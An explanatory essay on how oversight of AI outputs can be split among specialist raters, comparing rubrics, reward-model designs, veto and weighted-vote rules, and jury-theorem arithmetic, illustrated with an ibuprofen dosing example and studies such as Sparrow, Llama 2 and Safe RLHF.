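# Dividing Oversight of AI Among Raters by What Each Judges Best

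## Dividing a judgment into parts, and what authority over a part means

Companies that build AI systems use raters, who may be people or AI models, to judge the systems' outputs. They use these judgments to train the systems and to decide what to release. A single judgment usually covers several questions. Someone who marks an answer as good has normally considered whether it is accurate, whether it could hurt anyone and whether it reads well, and few people are equally good at judging all three. A chemist may immediately spot a false claim about solvents but fail to notice a condescending sentence. Should one rater decide all of these questions, or should different raters have final authority over different ones?

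An adult with back pain asks an AI system how much ibuprofen a person can take in a day, and mentions in passing a prescription for a blood thinner. The system answers, in a warm and confident tone, that the limit is 1,200 milligrams, the usual figure for adults who buy the drug without a prescription. It ends by suggesting that people on other medicines check with a pharmacist. A rater faces three sub-questions: is the dose correct, is the answer safe for this user, and is the tone right? The dose is correct as a general figure. But taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding, and sensible raters could differ on whether one mild line at the end makes the answer safe for this person. The overall verdict is the final judgment on the answer, for example to release it or to prefer it to another.

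### How developers use the judgments

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces the usual recipe to two projects of 2022, InstructGPT and HH-RLHF. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

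P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training then adjusts the AI system so its answers get higher numbers.

A single number carries very little information about why an answer won. If a rater preferred an answer because it had a proper warning about blood thinners, the reward model receives the preference but not the reason. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a now common remedy, the rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge scores one at a time. These scores must still be combined into one reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) gives the default method as a sum or an average, weighted where some criteria matter more.

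The judge that applies the rubric is often an AI model too. According to *Many Voices, One Reward*, early versions of the practice had GPT-4 score answers or compare them in pairs, and researchers soon used such verdicts in place of human feedback in simulated training.

Medical rubrics separate safety from other qualities in different ways. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical answers, assigns each criterion to one of five headings, including accuracy, safety and communication quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) puts safety violations under accuracy, and gives style items at most 3 points, while a safety-critical item can count for 10. Under the rubric in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), safety covers harmful statements but not omissions, which count against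 accuracy, grounding or usefulness. Yet *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study whose safety scale included whether the answer sent the user to a professional when it should have. So if the ibuprofen answer had no warning, that would be a safety failure under one scheme and a different kind of fault under another. This hardly matters with a single rater, but when different raters are responsible for different headings, the scheme determines which of them should catch the missing warning.

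A rubric divides a judgment into parts, but a single rater may still judge all of them. In *LiveMedBench*, a model grader checks the criteria under every heading, including accuracy and communication quality.

Release decisions have the same structure on a larger scale. Before a company releases a new model, some people test what it knows, others test what harm it could do, and someone has to decide from the findings whether to release it.

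### Three ways to divide the work

People who propose to divide rating can mean different things by it. In a division by sub-question, several raters each judge a different aspect of the same answer. For example, a pharmacist checks the 1,200 milligrams, a doctor judges whether the answer is safe for someone on a blood thinner, and an editor judges the tone.

A division by subject sends each item to people who know its field, such as code to programmers and medicine to doctors, and they judge everything about it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes health work that looks largely like this. More than 260 physicians from 26 specialties review example answers and assess whether they are accurate, clear, complete, appropriately cautious and useful. Medical training is a good reason to trust a physician's judgment that a dose is correct, but a weaker reason to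 trust the same physician's judgment that the answer is clear.

Routing sends each item to the rater most likely to judge it correctly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority verdict of human raters otherwise. All the raters answered the same sub-question, and routing didn't depend on the sentence's topic, so two sentences about ibuprofen could go to different raters.

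An organisation can use all of these divisions at once. It might send medical answers to doctors, ask the doctors only about safety, and consult them only when an AI rater is unsure. However, evidence for one division is not evidence for another. Doctors presumably judge medical answers better than programmers do, but that is no reason to think a doctor should leave judging the tone to someone else. The dispute about who should have authority over which part of a judgment is mainly about dividing by sub-question, and routing is the closest alternative.

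### Four kinds of authority

Giving the doctor the safety question leaves open how much the doctor's answer counts.

The strongest arrangement is decisive authority, the right to settle a sub-question whatever other raters think. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) call a member of a group decisive on a proposition if the group accepts it when that member does, and only then. They call this right an expert right when the group grants it because of what the member knows. A decisive member can make the group either accept or reject the proposition. A member who can only make the group reject it has a veto, which is the right to block an overall verdict but not to impose one.

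In a weighted vote, no rater decides alone. Each rater's vote has a set weight, and the option with the larger total wins. An adviser has no vote but gives an opinion to whoever decides, and that person may ignore it.

The differences show up when the raters disagree. Suppose the pharmacist, the doctor and the editor all accept the dose and tone of the ibuprofen answer, but it must also pass on safety before it goes out. The doctor disagrees with the other two about whether the closing line is enough of a warning. In the weighted vote, the doctor's vote counts for 1.5 and the others' for 1 each. If the doctor has a veto but does not use it, a simple majority of the three decides.

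| The doctor's authority | Doctor finds the answer unsafe, the other two find it safe | Doctor finds the answer safe, the other two find it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive authority on safety | Block | Release |
| Veto | Block | Block |
| Weighted vote | Release | Block |
| Advice | Up to whoever decides | Up to whoever decides |

The doctor with a veto can block the answer but cannot force its release, so the second row has no release. The doctor loses the weighted vote both times, 2 to 1.5. If the doctor's vote counted for more than 2, the weighted vote would in effect give the doctor decisive authority.

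Vetoes are appealing in medicine because an average score can hide a fatal error when the other marks are good. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* records critical failures separately for this reason.

Advisory authority is common in release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before deployment, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may recommend approval, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

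Aghion and Tirole's economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An organisation chart can therefore mislead about who controls a decision. An advisory group whose recommendations always go through has a good deal of real authority but no formal authority. A doctor with decisive authority over safety who signs whatever an AI judge proposes has kept the right to decide but given up control of the decision.

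### Competence, and why several raters can beat one

Assigning authority by what each rater judges best requires a measure of how well raters judge. The usual measure is competence, the probability that a rater judges a given sub-question correctly, where a correct answer exists. Competence depends on both the rater and the sub-question, so the same pharmacist might be right about doses 95% of the time and about safety 80% of the time.

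A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a rater makes. List's *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on how groups reach sound judgments, uses two figures, the probability of accepting a claim when it is true and the probability of not accepting it when it is false. A rater who approves every dose scores perfectly on the correct ones and catches none of the wrong ones. An overseer would want to know both figures, because letting a dangerous dose through does far more harm than delaying a sound one for an hour.

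Competence at judging the dose is clearly defined, because the correct limit is in the reference works and anyone can count how often a rater's verdict agrees with it. Jain and colleagues did the equivalent for factual claims, scoring each rating as correct if it matched a reference label on the sentence. Those labels came from high-quality human raters, so the standard was still human judgment, though more careful.

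Tone is harder, because a rater's judgment of it may be neither right nor wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* allows that judgments of taste might express desires, or beliefs that no fact makes correct. Much depends on how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, also titled *Jury Theorems*, notes that asking voters in a referendum what they prefer elicits a preference, while asking what would be better for the country at least seems to ask about a fact. Likewise, "Do you like the tone?" has no wrong answer, but "Would most people with back pain find this clear and calm?" has a right answer that a survey could find. Judging safety involves both a medical fact about bleeding and a view about how much risk is acceptable.

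When a correct answer does exist, the Condorcet jury theorem gives a reason to ask several raters. The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose three raters judge whether the dose is correct, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%, compared with 70% for a single rater. With more raters of the same kind, this probability rises towards 100%.

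The theorem needs each rater to be right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 35% of the time, less often than a single rater. The theorem also needs the raters' judgments to be independent, which is much harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that secret ballots do not guarantee independence, because raters who never speak to each other may still share the same evidence and ways of thinking. Three people who consult the same mistaken web page will tend to make the same mistake, and three copies of one AI model very likely will too. If the three always erred together, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one of them alone. Adding raters does not fix this, since even a huge group can do no better than the evidence its members share.

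Condorcet's version also assumes that all the raters are equally competent. If a pharmacist is right about doses 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, again with independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right only 79.2% of the time. The group would do better to let the pharmacist decide, because the colleagues wrongly outvote the pharmacist in 14.4% of cases and correct a mistake in only 3.6%.

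### Four views of who should decide

One response to that arithmetic is to assign each sub-question to specialists, raters chosen for their competence on it, and to treat their verdict on it as final. A combining rule then turns the separate verdicts into an overall one. An opposing view is that a single judge should decide the whole question, with the specialists as advisers at most. Others would count every rater's vote on every sub-question but give more weight to the more competent raters. Supporters of routing would send each item to whoever is more likely to be right about it, human or AI.

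The disagreement is partly about how much raters' competence varies between sub-questions. If the pharmacist, the doctor and the editor were about equally good at all three, dividing the questions among them would add little skill and lose the benefit of having several people judge each one. The views also differ on whether raters can judge the sub-questions separately. A warm, assured tone may make a rater more likely to believe the dose is right. This is an example of the halo effect, in which a general impression or a verdict on one sub-question shifts the verdicts on others. Tone can also affect safety directly, if it soothes someone who ought to be calling a doctor. The more the sub-questions affect one another, the stronger the case for having one judge assess them all.

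The remaining dispute is about responsibility. Suppose the ibuprofen answer also repeats a detail from another user's conversation. The dose is correct, the warning is adequate and the tone is fine, but nobody was assigned to check for leaks of private data. A single judge of the whole answer would be responsible for missing the leak, whereas the pharmacist, the doctor and the editor could each truthfully say that checking for it was not their job.

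## The view that specialists should decide their own part

The earlier arithmetic favoured letting the pharmacist decide the dose alone, but it assumed a lead of 30 percentage points over each colleague. Gaps in skill are often smaller than that, and dividing the questions has the drawback that fewer people judge each one. The philosopher Christian List gives the strongest formal argument for specialists, showing that even a small gap can be enough to justify the division.

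### List's distributed procedure

List calls the arrangement the distributed premise-based procedure. A group breaks its overall question into sub-questions, or premises, and splits its members into subgroups of about equal size, one for each sub-question. Each subgroup judges only its own sub-question and settles it by majority vote. The overall verdict follows logically from those answers, without another vote. For example, a university committee might give a junior academic tenure if and only if the candidate is excellent at both teaching and research. Some members assess only the teaching and others only the research, and the candidate gets tenure if both subgroups approve.

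This division affects accuracy in two opposite ways. People who concentrate on one question may get better at it. But each question also gets fewer votes, and Condorcet's theorem implies that a smaller majority is less reliable. If m raters are each right with probability r, and their errors are independent, the chance that more than half of them are right is

P(m, r) = Σ C(m, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(m − j), summed over every whole number j above m/2

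where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick j raters out of m.

List works through a case with twenty raters and two sub-questions. Without specialising, each rater is right 60% of the time on either question. If all twenty vote on both, the majority is right on each with probability 0.7553. If they instead split into two groups of ten, and concentrating on one question raises each rater's accuracy to 70%, each group's majority is right with probability 0.8497. The gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of votes, which by itself would have lowered the probability to 0.6331. An increase to about 65.2% would have been enough to match the 0.7553 achieved when all twenty vote on both questions.

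These figures count a tied vote as a failure. If the group broke ties by tossing a coin, the figures would rise to about 0.81 and 0.90, and the specialists would still be ahead. If errors on one question are independent of errors on the other, the chance of getting both right goes up from 57% to 72%.

The general theorem covers any group of n raters that divides evenly into k subgroups. If non-specialists are right with probability r, there is some higher level r\* such that a subgroup of n/k specialists, each more reliable than r\*, has a more reliable majority than all n non-specialists. It is no surprise that such a level exists, since specialists who never made mistakes would beat any fallible majority. What is surprising is how low it can be, as List's calculations show:

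| Accuracy without specialising | Needed with 2 sub-questions, 50 raters | Needed with 3 sub-questions, 51 raters | Needed with 4 sub-questions, 52 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

Fifty raters who start at 60% accuracy and split over two questions only need to exceed 63.93% for specialising to help. Raters who are already good must improve more. With four sub-questions, those who start at 75% must reach about 91%, cutting their errors from 25% to 9%. But they risk little by specialising, because a subgroup of thirteen whose accuracy didn't improve would still produce a correct majority almost 98% of the time.

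The argument is harder to support for small groups, which matter because a developer is unlikely to have fifty people rate every answer. If the pharmacist, the doctor and the editor were each right 70% of the time on every question, their majority would be right 78.4% of the time, and a specialist deciding alone would have to beat that. If each were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time, and a lone specialist who stayed at 90% would make more than three times as many mistakes. So with one specialist per question, the argument holds only if specialisation improves accuracy a lot or the other raters are fairly poor judges of the question.

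### What the argument assumes

Like Condorcet's theorem, this one requires independent errors. List describes the conditions as highly idealised, and cites an argument by Franz Dietrich that no situation justifies assuming both competence and independence. Specialists may be especially likely to make the same mistakes, because they have read the same textbooks and taken the same courses. In the twenty-rater example, if the ten specialists on a question always agreed, their majority would be right 70% of the time, compared with 75.5% for twenty independent non-specialists. If the non-specialists are instead the ones who err together, their extra votes add little accuracy, so dividing up the raters loses little.

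The theorem also assumes that every sub-question has a correct answer. List illustrates the difficulty with this assumption using the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to decide whether to have two legislative chambers. One sub-question was whether a second chamber would stabilise the regime, a factual matter. Another was whether stability was desirable, and on some views no independent fact settles that. The doctor's safety question also mixes fact and value, and the theorem gives no reason to let the doctor decide how much risk a user should be free to take.

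The group must also know how the parts determine the whole. A tenure committee can stipulate that excellence at both teaching and research is necessary and sufficient for tenure. Nobody has an equally complete list of criteria for AI answers, as the example of the leaked private detail showed, so all three specialists could be correct about their own parts and the overall verdict could still be wrong.

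Finally, the raters must report what they think. List warns that people can misreport their judgment on a premise to get the conclusion they want. For example, an editor who thinks the ibuprofen answer is dangerous could fail it on tone, even if the tone is fine, to get it rejected. List also warns that whoever chooses the premises can influence the outcome. Even when raters are honest, votes on the parts may contradict a vote on the whole. Dietrich and List's paradox of expert rights also shows that giving experts the final say on their own sub-questions can conflict with unanimous agreement when the sub-questions are logically connected.

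### Turning separate verdicts into one

List's procedure approves the whole exactly when every part passes, but that is only one possible combining rule. Suppose the system has written two answers to the ibuprofen question. The warm answer is the original one, with its mild closing line about pharmacists. The blunt answer gives the same dose but opens by telling the user not to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner unless a doctor agrees, and its tone is cold. Each specialist gives a score out of 10:

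| | Accuracy (pharmacist) | Safety (doctor) | Tone (editor) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answer | 9 | 4 | 9 | 22 |
| Blunt answer | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the warm answer wins, 22 to 21, because its good tone makes up for its weak warning. If safety counts double, the blunt answer wins, 29 to 26. Only the weights changed, so whoever sets them decides how much the safety score matters, even though the doctor has the final say on the score itself.

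If an answer must score at least 6 on every part, the warm answer fails on safety and the blunt one fails on tone, so neither goes out. This rule gives every specialist a veto, which protects users well against single faults but also blocks many good answers. Suppose three specialists each judge their own question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. An answer with exactly one fault gets through only 8.1% of the time, because one specialist must miss the fault while the other two correctly approve (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). A faultless answer gets through 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and with ten such specialists that falls to about 35%.

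The remaining rule maximises one score subject to a limit on another. Suppose it picks the answer with the highest total for accuracy and tone from those that score at least 6 on safety. The warm answer falls short on safety, so the user gets the blunt one despite its tone. Only the doctor has a veto under this rule, and the pharmacist's and editor's scores can still make up for each other. This fits the common view that good manners can't compensate for a dangerous omission, though they might compensate for a slightly less complete answer.

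So the same specialists, making the same judgments, can release the warm answer, the blunt answer or nothing at all. Assigning each part to its best judge does not determine which of these happens.

### Separate judgments in AI training

Developers began dividing judgments in this way before rubrics were common. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot built to answer factual questions. The researchers broke good behaviour into 23 short rules, including a ban on offering financial advice. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, each rater received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow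 had broken a given rule. After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

The raters for these tasks were partly different people, but they were not divided by skill. Many of those who chose between replies had never done the rule task. Glaese and colleagues suspect that these raters unknowingly preferred replies that broke rules, and give this as one possible reason Sparrow still failed on some rules, including the ban on medical advice. Their ignorance of the rules would do less harm if a reply had to pass every part of the evaluation, because the rule judges could then block a popular reply that broke a rule. In training, however, the researchers added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, so a high preference score could make up for a violation.

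When Sparrow chose among several candidate replies, it used a stricter formula that multiplied a preference term by the geometric mean of the rule scores. If one of 23 rules has a score of 0.01 and the others have a perfect score of 1, the ordinary average is 0.96, so the violation has little effect. The geometric mean is 0.82, which penalizes the reply noticeably but doesn't rule it out.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions. The same workers marked all three kinds: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers then combined the models' scores with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

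Workers from the same group also chose between whole answers, and the researchers trained another system on those choices. The system trained on separate errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance than this one. Judges preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, with ties in the remaining 45%. Dividing the question may not fully explain these results, because the workers had also marked where each error was. A reward that identifies a false sentence gives the system more to learn from than a reward for the whole answer, even when one person supplies both.

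The three reward models also conflicted with one another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the answers became about three quarters longer because the system copied large amounts of text from its sources. Without the factual model, the system answered directly but made things up. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers shorter, less complete and less accurate. So even if a specialist judged relevance perfectly, giving those judgments too much weight could make the answers worse.

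Meta used a different rule for its Llama 2 chatbots. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, the company trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score alone if Meta had marked the user's request as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. If Meta had marked the ibuprofen question as risky, a charming tone would have added nothing to the system's reward.

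The specialists here were the two reward models, which Meta trained on different mixtures of human judgments, though those judgments may have come from the same people. Each model outperformed the other on its own subject, but the safety model's lead was small. It agreed with the human choice on 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons, against 62.8% for the helpfulness model. On the helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model led by 63.2% to 56.2%. Giving the safety model authority over safety is also of limited use, because the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses on Meta's safety test, although 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe.

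In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) maximised helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. Their workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The same workers then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

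Training then maximised the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score. The weight λ rises when average harm is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and falls when average harm is below it. The researchers wanted to keep every answer under the limit, but that was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average. A few harmful answers can still get through if the others are safe enough. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

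To test the value of an adjustable weight, Dai and colleagues also trained systems with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the other's expense, and GPT-4 rated the systems with moderate weights below the one with the adjustable weight.

In this project, workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When the researchers checked the judgments themselves, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The same workers answered both questions, so specialisation can't explain the improvement. Some of the benefit people might credit to specialists could therefore come from asking clearer questions. In early discussions, however, the researchers found that workers might struggle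 to keep the two qualities apart, so they wrote guides with examples to help them.

### What replaced these methods

Later researchers kept the limit on harm but changed how they enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished system will stay within its limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other variants, including one that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model writes its answer. These methods improve the combining rule, and a developer could use any of them with one group of raters or several.

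Rubrics have made it easy to divide a judgment into many more than two or three parts. *RUBAS* (2026) lists their uses in medical and scientific reasoning, instruction following and long conversations, and applies them to the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. There are now more ways to combine the scores, too. Shan and Shao's survey includes methods that add weighted scores, learn how to combine them, adjust the weights when criteria overlap, or give a score more weight when the judge is more confident.

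Many rubrics come from domain experts, which looks like the specialist view in practice. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard, describe an example in detail in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their system rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the search found documents that answered the question, and explained their grades. The explanations fell under four headings: whether the rewrite kept the user's intent, kept the important names and numbers, made the question more specific, and was well formed.

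The researchers turned these headings into instructions for an AI judge, using weights that came from the experts. Before training, they checked that the judge ranked rewrites as the experts had. During training, the judge scored every new rewrite on all four criteria, and this score was combined with an automatic measure of how well the search worked. The experts had authority over the criteria and weights but did not judge the new rewrites. Because one AI judge answered all the sub-questions, this was not List's procedure, which requires specialists to answer them.

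*Autorubric* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. In one experiment, experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt for 402 prompts, and a single Gemini model judged all of them. The judging cost about $12 for the whole training run, which gives developers a reason to use an AI judge and keep the experts for writing criteria. But the average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell.

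Separate criteria can help training even if one judge is equally good at all of them. Bansal and colleagues used a common method that samples a group of outputs for each question and rewards each output according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all the outputs get the same score, the system learns nothing from that question. Suppose each of eight outputs has a 10% chance of success and the reward is simply pass or fail. The probability that all eight fail is 0.9^8, or 43%. A score with several parts can still distinguish a near miss from a much worse attempt. In the Vanguard experiments, outputs received different scores in 44% of groups under the combined reward, but in only 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The combined reward improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. These results are a good reason to divide a judgment into parts, but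 they don't bear on whether different raters should hold authority over those parts.

Adding up the points also has a drawback. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same total. An answer with the right dose and no warning might tie with one that has a good warning and the wrong dose. They treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, as an exam board can estimate ability from which questions a student got right. In tests on medical, scientific and other rubrics, their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than the standard training method they compared it with. But it assumes that all the criteria measure the same thing. That may suit eight criteria for a good scientific explanation better than it suits dose, safety and tone, since an answer can be better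 on one of these and worse on another.

### Many checkers with one vote each

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, came closer to using separate judges for separate questions. Their method improves a model's answers without further training. A model first writes several candidate answers to a problem. A set of AI checkers then examines each candidate, and each checker either approves or rejects it. The candidate with the most approvals wins:

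score of a candidate = number of approvals / number of checkers

Lifshitz and colleagues built 20 checkers from two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each checker looks at a particular aspect of an answer, such as its mathematical correctness, logic or facts. Some go through the answer step by step, and others give an immediate verdict. For each kind of problem, the researchers kept the set of checkers that gave the best results on a separate batch of questions. They therefore chose checkers by how well the group performed, and did not measure how good each one was at judging its own aspect.

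They tested the method on mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming. Each of eight models wrote 16 candidate answers to each problem. The checkers competed against a single reward model, which picked the best candidate, and self-consistency, which chose the most common answer. Across the 32 combinations of model and subject, the checkers beat the reward model in 21, tied in 5 and lost in 6. They beat self-consistency in 25, tied in 1 and lost in 6.

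The checkers' advantage was clearest in mathematics and general knowledge. When Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the answers, accuracy in mathematics was 66% with the checkers, 61.7% with the reward model and 59% with self-consistency. In science and programming, the checkers and the reward model were about equal overall, although in one programming test the checkers scored 32% and the reward model 51%. Each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models are now old, but the comparison is still relevant to the design.

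Several checkers might do better than one judge just because there are more of them. To test this, Lifshitz and colleagues compared the varied set with the best single checker asked the same number of times. The varied set scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 points or less, and 6 points lower in the other. Variety seems to help a little beyond the number of votes. But the checkers in a varied set could differ in their model and method as well as in what they looked for, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the question.

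In one case that shows what can go wrong, five checkers examined an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The checker responsible for unit conversions found no errors, because the problem contained no units, and approved the solution. Another checker, which gave an immediate verdict without working through the steps, also approved it. The other three found the mistake, so the majority was right.

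The unit checker correctly found no unit errors, but its approval counted as a vote for the whole solution. This may do no harm when the checkers are only ranking candidates, because a checker that finds no units in any of the 16 candidates approves them all and leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters more when an answer needs a certain number of approvals before release, because ten checkers with nothing relevant to examine could outvote the one that found a fatal error. Letting checkers abstain when their question does not apply would help, and so would requiring every part to pass.

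Lifshitz and colleagues gave all the checkers equal votes, which they name as a limitation because it ignores how confident or relevant each checker is. Equal voting also meant that no checker could settle any question alone. If the checker for mathematical correctness found an error, checkers assessing other things could outvote it. The results are evidence that asking different questions about each answer can help find the best answer, but they don't test the specialist view. A test would keep the same checkers and questions, let each checker's verdict settle its own question, and compare the result with an equal vote.

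## The view that one judge should decide the whole

The unit checker counted the lack of unit errors in the mathematics solution's favour, but a rater judging the whole solution would have had no reason to do so. Supporters of a single judge expect divided judgments to fail this way often, because whoever writes the sub-questions must decide what matters before seeing the answers.

### The case for a single judge

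Suppose a third answer to the ibuprofen question gives the daily limit as 1,000 milligrams, which is 200 too low, but clearly tells the user not to take the drug with a blood thinner unless a doctor agrees. The pharmacist has to mark the dose as wrong, so the answer fails under a rule that requires every part to pass. But a limit that is slightly too low does little harm, and the warning could prevent serious bleeding. A single judge can weigh the error against the warning and release the answer. The same judge could block an answer that overstated the limit, even if both errors lowered the accuracy score by the same amount.

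Sadler (2009) defends this view in detail in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, a paper on marking student work that compares two methods. In analytic grading, a teacher judges an essay on each of several preset criteria and combines the results by a rule. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the overall quality first and then explains the grade by citing particular features. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many essays different grades even if teachers never made mistakes.

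One reason is that any list of criteria leaves things out. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 items, but Sadler cites a collection of more than 50 that was still incomplete. If a teacher notices something important that isn't on the list, counting it breaks an implicit promise to students, but ignoring it leads to a grade that seems wrong. A judge of the whole ibuprofen answer, by contrast, could reject it for leaking a private detail.

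The rule for combining scores also causes problems. Teachers sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, as a top total would require, or mediocre even though it does well on each one. Sadler reports that many then adjust the separate scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments and found that they judged the work as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and the others used them mostly afterwards, to check or justify a grade. Separate scores may therefore record a single overall judgment that the marker divided up later.

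There is some evidence that lists miss important qualities in AI outputs too. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), expert teachers' comments on AI-made teaching designs pointed to clear differences between systems in creativity and usefulness. An AI judge using rubrics found gaps of less than 7% of the scale and gave every system close to full marks on several criteria. The teachers' own numerical ratings were also inconclusive, so the scoring format was probably at fault as well as the AI judge.

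Sadler's argument leaves out technical tasks where the criteria fully define quality, such as a method that only has to be correct, efficient and robust. The dose in the ibuprofen answer is close to this kind of case, because it only has to match the reference figure to be correct. It is much harder to write a list of criteria that fully defines whether the whole answer serves the user well.

A single judge also takes less work, since only one person reads the answer and nobody has to reconcile three reports. If a bad answer gets out, the organisation knows whom to ask about it, but it may not know why the judge approved it. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that voting on each part puts a group's reasons on record, so other people can contest the decision by attacking those reasons, while voting only on the whole keeps them private. An overseer who relies on a single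 judge would need to require written reasons to get the same benefit.

### Voting on the whole and voting by parts

Bovens and Rabinowicz mainly ask whether a group is more accurate when it votes on the whole or by parts. When voting on the whole, each member considers every part, reaches an overall verdict and votes on that. When voting by parts, the group settles each part by majority, as in List's procedure. Every member judges every part in both cases, so the comparison doesn't depend on specialists.

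Voting on each part of a question and voting on the whole can give different results. Suppose an answer may go out only if its dose is correct and it is safe. The pharmacist doubts only the dose, the doctor doubts only the safety, and the editor doubts neither. If they vote on each part, both parts pass by 2 votes to 1 and the answer goes out. If they vote on the whole, the answer is blocked, because two of the three raters think it should not go out.

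To see how often each procedure goes wrong, suppose that each rater is right 70% of the time on each question, and that all their errors are independent. If the dose is correct and the answer is safe, a rater approves the whole with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, ignoring any other grounds for approval. The chance that at least two of three approve is

3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ = 0.485

Under voting by parts, the majority is right on each question with probability 0.784, as in the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem. Both parts therefore pass with probability 0.784² = 0.615.

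If the correct answer to only one of the two questions is yes, a rater approves the whole by being right about that question and wrong about the other, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A majority of the three raters does so with probability 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ = 0.114. Voting by parts approves the whole with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169.

| Chance of release | One rater alone | Three raters voting on the whole | Three raters voting by parts |
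|---|---|---|---|
| Dose correct and answer safe | 49% | 48.5% | 61.5% |
| Only one of the two is true | 21% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Neither is true | 9% | 2.3% | 4.7% |

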